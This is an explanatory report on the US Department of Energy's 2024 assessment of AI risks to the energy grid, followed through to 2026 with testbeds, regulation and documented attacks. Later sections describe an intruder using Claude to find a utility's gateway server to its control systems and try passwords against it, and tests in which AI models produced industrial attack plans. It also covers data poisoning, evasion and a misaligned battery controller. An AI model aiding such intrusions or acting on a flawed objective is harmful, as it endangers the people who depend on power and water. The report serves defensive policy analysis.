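# The US Department of Energy's 2024 Assessment of AI Risks to Critical Energy Infrastructure

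## The 2023 order and the ninety-day assessment

In April 2024 the US Department of Energy (DOE) published its first assessment of the potential benefits and risks of artificial intelligence for the country's energy infrastructure. DOE (2024) expected AI to improve nearly every aspect of the energy sector, including its security and reliability, and thought that operators could manage most of the risks of deploying it if they followed good practice. It also warned, as S&P Global reported, that hostile actors might use AI to attack the sector whether or not energy companies used AI themselves.

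DOE did this work because Executive Order 14110 required it. President Biden signed the order, a long directive on the development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. One short section, 4.3, dealt with critical infrastructure, which US law defines as systems and assets so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy sorts these systems into 16 sectors, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. Energy is one of these sectors, while dams and nuclear reactors are counted separately, although both produce electricity. Every sector has at least one sector risk management agency, the federal body that deals with its companies on security from day to day, and DOE is that agency for energy.

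### What the order required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave each of these agencies 90 days to assess the risks of using AI in its sector, including how deploying AI might make systems more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and to consider how to reduce those vulnerabilities. Each agency had to coordinate with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that looks for risks affecting several sectors, and then send its assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security. According to GAO, the deadline was January 29, 2024. Agencies had to repeat the assessment at least once a year, so the second was due at the end of January 2025, but President Trump revoked the order days before that.

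This passage did not require DOE to publish anything. Agencies only had to submit their sector assessments to another part of the government. The next paragraph of the order, by contrast, required the Treasury to issue a "public report" on how financial institutions should manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks. DOE therefore went further than section 4.3 required by publishing a summary of its assessment.

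The order also required DHS to write AI safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure within 180 days. DHS based them partly on CISA's analysis of the sector assessments and dated them April 26, 2024, the same date as DOE's summary report. White House officials then had another 240 days, which would have run to late December 2024, to coordinate steps toward making the guidelines mandatory in whole or in part. An agency writing its assessment in January 2024 therefore had some reason to think that its findings would indirectly inform binding rules.

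The order did not ensure that the guidelines would become mandatory for the electric grid. DOE does not write the grid's security rules, and an independent regulator oversees them. The order only encouraged such regulators to contribute to the assessments and to consider mandating the guidelines.

### An adviser to the sector

Congress set out the duties of a sector risk management agency in a defense act of January 2021. According to GAO, these duties are to provide expertise, assess risks to the sector and help its companies manage those risks. They are advisory and don't let DOE order a utility to change how it uses software.

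Binding reliability standards come instead from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-governmental body certified by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the independent regulator. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) explains that Congress authorized the commission to certify a body to develop and enforce these standards. NERC's standards include a set on cybersecurity. The law covers the bulk power system, roughly the large power plants and high-voltage lines, and expressly excludes facilities used in local distribution.

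According to the Utilities Technology Council, a trade association, NERC's standards in practice cover more than 1,500 megawatts of generation in a single location, or transmission lines of 100 kilovolts and up (UTC 2021). Distribution networks typically run below 40 kilovolts, so nearly all of them fall outside the standards, as do smart meters and household service. States and localities regulate these instead.

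The share of the system that this leaves out is harder to determine. Krejsa (2025), in *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*, testimony to a House subcommittee, said that only 10–20% of the electricity system was under federal cybersecurity oversight. Krejsa cited GAO reports from 2019 and 2021 and did not say whether the percentage measures miles of line, substations, customers or something else, so the figure is rough and partly dated. It is consistent with what FERC and UTC describe, since the wires that reach homes and shops make up so much of the grid.

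DOE's conclusions about AI are only advisory for most of the local grid. For example, if a town's utility buys AI software to determine how to reroute power around a fallen line in a residential district, NERC's standards will generally not apply to it. The utility's state or local regulator determines whether the software must be tested in a particular way before it is switched on.

The rerouting software also illustrates the distinction between information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT). IT handles office work such as email, billing and customer records. OT is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as the system that reads voltages at a substation and opens its circuit breakers. The distinction matters because a mistake by an AI system that controls the breakers can cut power to a neighborhood, whereas a mistake by an AI spam filter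 leads an employee to miss a message or open one that should have stayed in quarantine.

Companies typically keep firewalls between the two, as *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) notes in its account of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An AI tool that spans both sides would give an attacker more ways in than a tool confined to one. The workshop's participants added that operators of energy systems can take them offline only in limited windows, and that testing an AI application that controls physical equipment may cost too much or be technically impossible.

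### CISA's template and DOE's extra category

CISA held a workshop for the agencies on November 6, 2023. In December, when at least a third of the ninety days had passed, it gave them a template with sections for the assessment's method, the uses of AI in the sector, the risks, and ways to reduce them. A companion guide, also from December, sorted the risks into preliminary categories. Most agencies told GAO that they followed this material in preparing their assessments.

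CISA's guide had three categories:

- **Attacks using AI**, in which an attacker uses AI to plan, automate or scale up a physical attack or a cyberattack. One example in the guide is tricking people into revealing sensitive information about infrastructure.
- **Attacks targeting AI systems**, in which someone manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure so that it acts harmfully.
- **Failures in AI design and implementation**, in which no attacker is involved and the system malfunctions because of how people planned, built or ran it.

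The first of these, attacks that use AI, went slightly beyond the assignment. Section 4.3 covered the use of AI "in critical infrastructure sectors" and singled out the possible effects of deploying it there. But an attacker can use a chatbot to write better phishing emails even if the targeted utility has deployed no AI. Because CISA included such attacks, DOE could address hostile actors who use AI regardless of what the sector does, and this became its most pointed warning.

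DOE sorted its findings into four categories. Three correspond to CISA's categories under other names: hostile applications of AI, adversarial attacks against AI, and unintentional failure modes. The fourth is compromise of the AI software supply chain, in which someone tampers with the software before the energy company runs it.

There is a decent case for separating supply chain compromise from attacks targeting AI systems, although CISA's scheme would presumably group the two together. A utility can guard its own network and watch how its own AI behaves, but it can see much less of what happened at the vendor or the vendor's suppliers, and it doesn't employ the people who would have to fix the problem. CISA kept the same three categories when it revised the template in August 2024, according to GAO's description of the revision.

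DOE also spent much of its effort on the benefits of AI, which section 4.3 had not mentioned. It identified ten broad sets of applications for energy infrastructure. This was partly because the template had a section for uses of AI, and GAO found that all 17 assessments it examined (one for each sector, plus one for elections) identified such uses. But DOE went further and put the benefits first in the title of its public document, *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure*.

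### The assessment and its public summary

DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER), which carries out the department's role as sector risk management agency, led the assessment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory in California, supported it. The two have kept working together on AI, and in July 2026 DOE announced that they had developed Stormbreaker, a testbed for evaluating large language models and AI agents in power systems and operational technology (DOE 2026).

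CESER also took input from the owners and operators of energy infrastructure, though DOE's release calls them only "energy sector partners" and names none. GAO asked the sector coordinating councils, the private bodies that represent each sector's companies, whether their agencies had sought their views on AI risks, and 17 of the 18 that answered said yes. Their answers make real consultation likely in the energy sector too, but don't show how many companies CESER heard from or whether small rural utilities were among them.

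The order led to two documents, which people often treat as one. DOE prepared the interim assessment for DHS within the 90 days. The summary report is the public document, dated April 26, 2024 and released on April 29, about three months after the interim assessment was due. DOE added to the confusion. The headline of its release announced an "Initial Risk Assessment", and CESER's director, Puesh Kumar, spoke of "the assessment we are releasing today", although the body of the release states that the public document summarizes an interim assessment.

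DOE does not appear to have made the interim assessment public. Outside analysts have worked from the summary, as Crichton and colleagues did when they compiled uses of AI in the energy sector. GAO's auditors read the full set of assessments, but because the contents might be sensitive, they reported on the assessments only as a group and did not link any finding to a named sector or agency.

It is reasonable to keep such a document closed, since a frank account of where AI would weaken the grid would also interest people who want to attack it. But readers then have to take the reasoning on trust. They cannot check how likely DOE thought any particular failure was, or whether it tried to estimate this at all. They cannot see which companies already used AI and for what, as opposed to which uses CESER thought plausible. They also cannot tell whether the document DHS received in January was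 as reassuring as DOE's public position that good practice makes most deployment risks manageable.

DOE described the assessment as an initial survey rather than a comprehensive evaluation. It announced listening sessions with the energy sector for the summer of 2024 and an updated assessment by the end of that year.

The order defined AI as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This definition covers both large language models and statistical models for forecasting electricity demand, of a kind that long predates chatbots. Crichton and colleagues found that when DOE discussed AI that would direct or assist the control of energy infrastructure, it did not specify whether it meant generative or traditional models. They considered generative systems harder to manage, because people have trouble interpreting how the models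 process their inputs and the models can behave unpredictably or produce false information. An engineer could accept that the risks of a forecasting model are manageable and still reasonably want a separate argument for a language model that helps to run a substation.

### The other reports of the same week

DOE released its summary along with many other AI announcements. Its general release on April 29 listed the risk assessment alongside two documents with confusingly similar names (DOE, 2024).

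| Document | Who produced it | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* | CESER, with Lawrence Livermore | Security: ten sets of applications and four categories of risk |
| *AI for Energy: Opportunities for a Modern Grid and Clean Energy Economy* | DOE; its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies presents it | Near-term opportunities in running and expanding the grid |
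| *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Energy* | DOE's national laboratories | Long-term research challenges |

Readers most often confuse the second document with the risk assessment. DOE wrote it under the same executive order, but its purpose is to find opportunities for AI, though it mentions the danger of misuse. DOE's *AI for Energy* (2024) page describes four areas where AI could help soon: grid planning, permitting, operations and reliability, and resilience. Its examples include faster models for studying transmission capacity, language models that help with federal permit reviews, and better forecasts of renewable generation. DOE gathered views for the document through a formal request for information and listening sessions hosted by the White House science office.

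The two reports are easy to confuse in press coverage. Utility Dive covered them in a single article as "a pair of reports", taking the uses of AI from one and the categories of risk from the other. The article was accurate, but anyone who quotes it secondhand could mistakenly attribute enthusiasm for AI in permitting to the security office. The laboratories' report adds to the confusion because Argonne National Laboratory's press release, *How artificial intelligence can transform U.S. energy infrastructure*, calls it "the AI for Energy report". That report came out of a two-day meeting of a hundred experts at Argonne, and DOE's *AI for Energy* page lists its topics as nuclear energy, the power grid, carbon management, energy storage and energy materials.

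## What DOE concluded about using AI to run the grid

DOE's ten sets of AI applications cover four kinds of work: monitoring the grid (including detecting malicious events), predicting its behavior, planning changes to it, and controlling it. AI is easiest to justify in prediction and planning, because an engineer can check a forecast or a study before anyone acts on it.

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory collected examples of all four from the electricity industry in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), a report on transmission and distribution for DOE's Grid Deployment Office. Their examples show what this work looked like in practice about 17 months after DOE's summary report.

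| Kind of work | What the AI does | Example from Stewart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Finds faults and unusual readings in sensor data and images | California utilities use sensors and AI models to spot fire danger near power lines |
| Predicting | Forecasts demand, wind and solar output, and equipment failures | Entergy Louisiana uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing |
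| Planning | Simulates how new power plants would affect the grid | Southwest Power Pool, a regional grid operator, is developing a tool to speed up connection studies that take 18 to 27 months |
| Controlling | Chooses adjustments to voltage, power flows or batteries, and sometimes carries them out | Entergy Louisiana's system reroutes power around problems |

The benefits are plausible but hard to estimate, since many of the figures come from the companies that built or bought the tools. Southwest Power Pool thought its tool could shorten the studies by up to 80%, but it gave that number before the first pilots. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was also working with MIT on machine learning for planning new connections.

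### Active control

DOE's most important finding about operations concerned active control, in which AI helps adjust equipment while the grid is running. DOE distinguished AI-assisted operation from AI-directed operation. If a line is overloading, an AI-assisted system shows the operator that moving two switches would shift some of the load to a neighboring line, then waits for a decision. Engineers call this human-in-the-loop. An AI-directed system moves the switches itself. A person may still watch and step in, which makes it human-on-the-loop, but only after the power has been rerouted.

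DOE judged that AI was unlikely to control critical systems autonomously in the near term, because errors could have serious consequences. This was a forecast of what operators would choose to do, not a prohibition, and it allowed that AI might control less critical equipment sooner.

The grid already relies heavily on automation that acts without a human decision. Protective relays detect a fault and trip a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second, much faster than any person could approve it. A conventional relay follows settings that an engineer chose and can test, while a model trained on data may respond to an unfamiliar situation in a way that nobody anticipated. For tasks at that speed, nobody can review an action before it happens, so the utility has to choose between a fixed rule and an AI that acts without approval.

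DOE's forecast has held up fairly well. In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues wrote that the industry was still cautious about fully autonomous optimization because of safety concerns. Researchers have studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for dispatching batteries and switching lines. A badly trained model could push the grid past its voltage or frequency limits. Developers can train it on a simulated grid first, but the simulation has to be accurate, and Stewart and colleagues considered good grid models a separate challenge. One compromise is for a neural network to propose an action and a conventional physics calculation to check it before it takes effect.

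The large grid operators have mostly described AI tools that advise staff. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations for its control room. According to Stewart and colleagues, California's grid operator was piloting an assistant that picks out what matters for the grid from outage reports, which staff otherwise sift through by hand. Marc Spieler of the chipmaker Nvidia told Utility Dive that humans would remain in the loop for now. The same article reported a concern that the algorithms could bypass human decisions and cause the reliability failures that utilities hope to avoid.

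There are exceptions, and Entergy Louisiana is the best documented. Its system reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems. The average is about 90 minutes per outage, so the second figure probably measures how long the outages would have lasted, not how many customers they would have affected. It is also unclear how much automatic switching contributed. Stewart and colleagues described the same system as a way to find failing transformers so crews can replace them in time, which would prevent outages without AI controlling anything.

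Wildfire monitoring in California also comes close to AI-directed operation. When a model flags a high risk of fire, the system can trigger a response such as cutting power to a line. Stewart and colleagues did not specify whether a person confirms that step, which makes a large difference. More such cases are likely. The meter company Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports over 13 million devices at the edge of the grid. Possible uses include voltage optimization. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that DOE's Genesis Mission was also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

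These individual cases don't show how much equipment AI controls overall, but they suggest that by late 2026 AI was advising operators in many places and acting alone in a few, mostly on local networks.

### Failures without an attacker

DOE named four unintentional failure modes: bias, extrapolation, misalignment and AI's energy use.

Bias arises when the training data misrepresent the system. For example, a utility might train a model on past fault reports to rank repairs. If customers in one district rarely report flickering lights, the model will rate that district's equipment as being in good condition, and the utility will keep sending crews elsewhere.

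Extrapolation is a model's failure under conditions that its training data did not include. The growth of data centers could cause such failures. Utilities have long predicted demand from the weather and the time of day. Stewart and colleagues pointed out that these variables do not capture a data center's demand, which depends on how much computing its users and AI systems request. A forecasting model with an excellent record could therefore become very inaccurate after a large data center opens nearby, and the operator could not foresee this from the model's past performance.

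Misalignment means the AI pursues the objective it was given, but that objective leaves out something people care about. Batteries are a good example, because their owners earn money by selling power at high prices, but the grid also depends on them in emergencies.

Here is an invented example. A battery holds 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy and the current price is $300 per MWh, so selling everything now earns $30,000. There is a 5% chance that the grid will soon need all of this energy to prevent outages, which would cost customers $10,000 for every MWh they go without. The expected cost of selling is then

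$$0.05 \times 100 \times \$10{,}000 = \$50{,}000.$$

Selling loses $20,000 on average once the outages are counted. With these numbers, the battery should hold its energy whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 3%. The calculation ignores what the owner could earn by selling later, which would make holding even more attractive. But an AI that maximizes revenue sells in every case, because its objective does not include the outages. More data or a more capable model would not help, because the fault is in the objective its designers gave it.

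The error would also be hard to notice, because in 19 cases out of 20 no emergency follows and the owner makes $30,000.

The fourth item, AI's energy use, doesn't belong with the others because it is a side effect of AI's growth, not an AI error. A data center can strain the local grid even when the models it runs give correct answers, so checking a utility's own models more carefully wouldn't reduce the strain.

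Electricity demand from AI has since become one of the main issues in electricity planning. In a February 2026 order on connecting large customers, the New York Public Service Commission (2026) anticipated "significant and unprecedented load growth" and listed data centers among the developments that can need substantial service. Stewart and colleagues described AI as both the cause of the new planning problems and part of the solution, since utilities are buying AI tools to cope with the demand. DOE had listed this demand as one of four failure modes in 2024, and the other three concern the technology that utilities are now adopting in response.

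### Attacks on AI systems and their supply chain

Under adversarial attacks against AI, DOE discussed three types in general terms:

- **Poisoning** happens before or during training. The attacker slips false examples into the data, so that the model learns the wrong lesson. A fault detector might learn that a certain dangerous pattern of readings is normal.
- **Evasion** happens while the model is in use. The attacker leaves the model alone and alters what it sees, for example by changing a few sensor readings just enough that a failing transformer looks healthy.
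- **Data extraction** aims at information. The attacker queries the model repeatedly to recover sensitive material from its training data, such as the layout of a network or customers' patterns of consumption.

This division is standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists poisoning, evasion and privacy breaches among the main subjects of its taxonomy of such attacks (NIST (2025)).

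Poisoning, extraction and evasion call for different defenses. A utility can reduce the risk of poisoning by controlling who may change its training data, and of extraction by limiting what goes into the model and who may query it. Evasion is harder to stop with such controls, because an attacker who can tamper with a sensor on a remote pole doesn't need to reach the utility's databases. The model also shows no sign of damage afterward.

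In a compromise of the AI software supply chain, another of DOE's categories, the attacker tampers with a component, such as a code library, a model trained by someone else, or a vendor's update, before the utility installs it. Such an attack may have nothing to do with how AI learns. Malicious code in a library can steal passwords whether the program using it is an AI demand forecaster or ordinary billing software. This category overlaps with poisoning when a vendor unknowingly ships a model that an attacker has poisoned.

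AI increases this exposure because so few users build everything themselves. Stewart and colleagues noted that companies adapt large pre-trained models to new tasks to save time, data and computing power. They also found that smaller utilities often buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to get providers to change them. Even OpenAI, a leading AI developer, had a near miss in April 2026 when an attack infected a popular open-source library, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. A rural electric cooperative has far fewer people to look for such attacks.

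DOE has since built a way to measure some of these weaknesses. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which CESER and Lawrence Livermore launched on April 14, 2026. A utility or vendor uploads a model, runs simulated attacks against it and learns how likely it is to behave unsafely or leak sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker gets in. Because different models face the same tests, a buyer can see how much more robust one is than another.

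The testbed is an advance on the 2024 assessment, which could only describe such attacks in general terms. But CESER published no test results with the launch, so it is not yet clear how well energy models withstand them. Testing also requires uploading the model, and a utility that bought a finished product with AI inside may not have access to it. The vendor would then have to agree to the test. A model can also withstand every attack on the list and still fail against one the testers did not think of.

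Language models pose another difficulty because their behavior depends on much besides the model itself. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how Stormbreaker, the follow-up to Mjölnir, lets users change one element at a time, such as the instructions, the available tools or the environment, and measure the effect. Users can also make a task steadily harder until the model fails. A good result from one utility's setup may not carry over to another's, so this kind of testing has to continue after purchase.

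### Whether good practice is enough

DOE concluded that operators could mitigate most of these risks through best practices, data protection and human supervision. This is persuasive for ordinary failures, because engineers can address them with existing methods. They can test a forecasting model on unusual weather, add reliability to the objective that a battery's controller optimizes, and check a recommendation against a physics calculation.

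DOE's claim that most risks can be mitigated is weaker for deliberate attacks, and DOE acknowledged that defenses could not guarantee security against sophisticated ones. This doesn't contradict the claim, since mitigating a risk doesn't mean eliminating it and "most" allows for exceptions. But the number of risks mitigated is a poor measure of how much harm is still possible. The attackers best able to cause a large blackout are also the most likely to get past standard defenses, so a utility could address nine risks out of ten and remain exposed to the worst one.

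DOE warned that operators might rely too heavily on AI that supports their decisions, which would make human supervision less effective. An operator who has accepted hundreds of good recommendations has little reason to question the next, yet the invented battery example shows that a bad objective can produce a long run of apparent successes. Stewart and colleagues worried that growing dependence on AI could condition people not to understand the system they are running. If so, human supervision becomes a weaker safeguard as the AI improves, because staff have less practice when they need to overrule it.

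Supervisors also need to know what the AI did. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, cited an expert who thought that few utilities would be able to retrace what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. That is one person's judgment, but Wilden also reported that outputs utilities cannot audit were holding back wider use. An industry panel covered in T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* made a similar point about inspections, stressing that a utility must understand why an AI flagged a defect before sending out a crew.

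DOE's reassurance rested partly on best practice guidance that still needed work. In its April 2024 release, DOE found a "clear need for regularly updated, risk-aware best practice guidance". In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues wrote that there was no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and that standards would not keep pace with adoption. They expected utilities that saw the risks to adopt AI anyway, for fear of missing out on savings.

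DOE advised matching safeguards to the consequences if the AI fails. An AI that writes customers' energy reports can run with little supervision, but one that controls protective equipment may need a conventional backup and a way for people to take over. This advice is more useful to a utility than the finding that most risks are manageable, because it shows where to focus effort.

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to submit a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, along with their policies for managing them. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will compare these policies with commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. The commission's concerns included hallucinations, cyberattacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness", which is close to what DOE called extrapolation.

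The order matters partly because state regulators oversee the local networks that NERC's standards mostly don't cover. It also requires more detail than DOE made public. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, a distinction DOE had not drawn clearly, and must report again twice a year. The first inventories were due in mid-November 2026.

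They should help establish whether any New York utility lets AI operate its equipment. In the uses described when the inquiry began, AI supplies information and does not operate the grid. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentioned facility inspections, outage modeling and customer service. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it also uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers, and the New York Power Authority has used it to analyze drone data on vegetation.

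## How DOE weighed AI-aided attacks against AI-aided defense

DOE covered attackers' AI systems under hostile applications of AI. A utility cannot list or test these systems as it can its own.

DOE named six ways AI could help an attacker. Before an attack, it could search documents for information about a target, infer details the documents leave out, and model possible attacks to help design one. During the attack, it could control devices such as drones, let malware adapt to its surroundings, and help the attacker avoid detection.

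Skilled attackers could already do much of this without AI. In 2015, years before today's language models, hackers caused a power outage in Ukraine that left more than 200,000 customers without electricity for hours, according to Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* (2026). AI mainly changes how much skill and labor an attack takes. DOE claimed that AI might let less skilled attackers succeed and might make skilled ones more effective.

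More unskilled attackers would probably mean more attempts, many against small utilities with weak security, and basic precautions would stop a good share of them. Skilled attackers might not strike more often, but AI could help them get through better defenses or hit several sites at once. The number of attempts would therefore be a poor measure of a utility's exposure to a seriously damaging attack.

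### What AI offers defenders

DOE also expected AI to help defenders, above all in detecting malicious events. An AI detection system learns what normal activity looks like and can flag departures from it at machine speed, using data from both IT and OT.

Suppose someone logs in to an engineer's account from an unfamiliar place, and ten minutes later a substation receives an unexpected command to open a breaker. The engineer might be traveling, and the command might be part of maintenance, but together the two events justify an urgent phone call. If one team watches the office network and another watches the substations, neither may connect them. Software that analyzes both data streams as they arrive is more likely to do so.

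DOE also wanted to use AI in CESER's Energy Threat Analysis Center, where government and industry analysts study threats to the sector together. DOE said it aimed to keep programs like this one working at the speed and scale a changing energy system requires.

Finally, DOE pointed out that not adopting AI has a downside. A utility that avoids AI avoids its failures but gives up one way of catching attackers. This is a good argument for AI that detects attacks but a much weaker one for AI in general, since a program that schedules batteries does nothing to keep hackers out and gives them one more system to attack.

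### A comparison without a verdict

DOE described how AI could help attackers and defenders but did not judge which would gain more. It gave no probabilities for any of the hostile uses, a gap that GAO later found in other agencies' assessments too. Leaving them out was defensible because there was little evidence to base them on in early 2024. But as a result, the assessment doesn't help a utility decide whether to spend its money on a detection system or on two more security staff.

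DOE's view that operators could mitigate most risks concerned the AI that utilities deploy. A utility can switch off a forecasting model that proves unreliable, but it has no such control over an attacker's model, and delaying its own use of AI wouldn't delay the attacker's. Citing DOE as having found the risks of AI to the grid "manageable" stretches the finding to cover AI-aided attacks, to which it doesn't apply.

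DOE's one specific proposal about hostile use of AI was to review, with the energy sector, how publicly available energy data affects the security of infrastructure owners, including when someone applies AI tools to it. Companies and agencies publish a great deal about the energy system because planners, markets and the public need it. Each document may be harmless by itself, but AI could infer sensitive information from many of them together.

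DOE does not appear to have published the results of such a review, and it is unclear whether it carried one out. The review would have been difficult because the danger lies in combinations of documents, while reviewers usually judge whether a given document is too sensitive to release. There are far too many combinations to check by hand, and the results would change over time because a better model can infer more from the same documents. Withdrawing data would also deny access to researchers and developers of new power plants, while anyone who had already downloaded a copy would keep it.

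The reviewers could have given an AI model the public record and seen what it worked out about a particular utility. This would have directly tested two of the six hostile uses of AI that DOE identified and shown which documents mattered most.

### AI-aided attacks in 2026

In 2024, DOE mostly described what attackers might do. By the end of 2026, there were documented cases of attackers using AI against operational technology, though none of those described here caused a blackout.

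One of the most detailed accounts of an AI-aided attack comes from Mexico. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area, as part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organizations. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, draws on more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

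The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, but within hours Claude identified a server that connected the office network to the control systems and assessed it as a valuable target. It then tried many passwords, none of which worked. Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

This partly supports the first half of DOE's claim. An attacker without meaningful knowledge of OT reached the entrance to an OT system, which would normally have taken more time and expertise, but a password stopped the attack there. The attacker used publicly known techniques. Dragos concluded that current models did not give attackers new capabilities specific to industrial systems. The models did make those systems easier to notice for an intruder already in the office network.

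On August 19, 2026, several federal agencies warned that unidentified attackers in a campaign inside the United States were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and other machinery. The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* explains that the energy, water and agricultural industries all use such controllers. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, listed energy among the most affected sectors.

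DOE was one of the agencies that issued the warning, according to WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing center. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* quotes the agencies as writing that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. DOE had presented nearly the same idea as a possibility in 2024, but the warning described an actual campaign.

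It is less clear how much damage the scripts did. WaterISAC described the attackers as conducting reconnaissance and developing capabilities, which is less severe than TechRadar's headline that industries were "being hit" at an unprecedented scale. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a copy of which the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) posted, the agencies listed damage that exploitation "could lead to", such as broken equipment, safety incidents and cascading failures.

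Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported that at about the same time, hackers changed the water pressure in some American towns, where officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The type of device that the AI-generated script targeted played a key role in those attacks, which makes a connection plausible but does not show that the script caused any of the disruption.

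The most serious attack of the year on an energy site is even harder to attribute to AI. Hackers linked to Iran shut down a British power plant for four days, Townsend reported in August in *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026). The shutdown reportedly did not affect the country's wider power supply. Sabin noted that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. In the United States, Iran-affiliated hackers were already exploiting internet-facing controllers in the spring, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), another warning that DOE joined. These attackers had plenty of weakly protected equipment to target, whether or not they used AI.

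Experts told Sabin that AI was reducing the time and expertise hackers needed to exploit existing weaknesses, but not fundamentally changing how they break in. If so, much of the defense against hostile AI does not require AI. The federal agencies advised operators to isolate their controllers from the internet and install software updates promptly, which would have been good advice ten years earlier. Dragos added that prevention would become less effective as models improved, so operators also need to detect intruders who get past it.

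Models are improving quickly at the planning stage. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, described tests by the security company Frenos, which gave 10 models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific goal. Across 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan, the results differed enormously:

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
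|---|---|
| Best three models | Roughly 90% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without supervision. The best open-weight model scored only 36.2%, so none of the top three can be open-weight. For now, the companies that run the strongest planners can refuse dangerous requests or cut off a user, although the Mexican attacker still got a great deal of help from commercial models. Frenos expected freely available models to catch up eventually.

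In the tests, the models only planned attacks, and a plan that works on paper can fail against a real plant. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison, and it has a commercial interest in the results because it sells security. But its co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have raised the scores.

### Shields, swords and slow patches

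The federal government's main response to AI-aided attacks is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. President Trump created it by executive order on June 2, 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in July. Companies and open-source developers report flaws, many of which AI can now find, and the clearinghouse coordinates checks on them, ranks them and tells defenders what to fix first.

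The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, according to CyberScoop. The White House said Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, but did not say how many had been fixed. It named the Department of Homeland Security, CISA and the Department of War as other participants, but did not mention DOE. DOE may contribute in ways the announcement left out. If it doesn't, the people ranking the vulnerabilities will have to find out elsewhere which ones could interrupt the power supply.

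That number matters more than the number of flaws found. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as AI finds it, but a defender benefits only after someone has written, tested and installed a patch. Installing one on a power plant controller may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown. Testing is also risky, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic. Sabin noted that even a failed attack can disrupt it, and a careless scan by the owner presumably can too.

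In an interview with S&P Global (2026), Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, called AI "both a shield and a sword" and wanted the industry to use it as a shield. But Coe also said that the industry and government must be ready to fix vulnerabilities as quickly as AI finds them. This condition distinguishes Coe's view from similar remarks, which sometimes mean that AI's effects balance out. Many utilities will struggle to meet the condition because operators often lack staff and money for security.

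Defenders have an advantage when they get access to new models first. Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model to certain groups because of cybersecurity concerns, and Gold Eagle uses models of this kind. S&P Global reported that officials contacted the utility industry earlier in the year, when such models seemed close to release. A few months of exclusive access could let a software company find and fix many flaws before attackers had an equally capable tool. The advantage would be smaller for a rural utility with old equipment and nobody available to install the fixes.

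The June order told federal agencies to help local utilities, among others, get AI-enabled security tools. DOE was also paying for a program that assesses the IT and OT security of the association's members. The association extended the application deadline through July so that more members could take part. Given how the documented attacks worked, these assessments may do as much good as a new AI tool.

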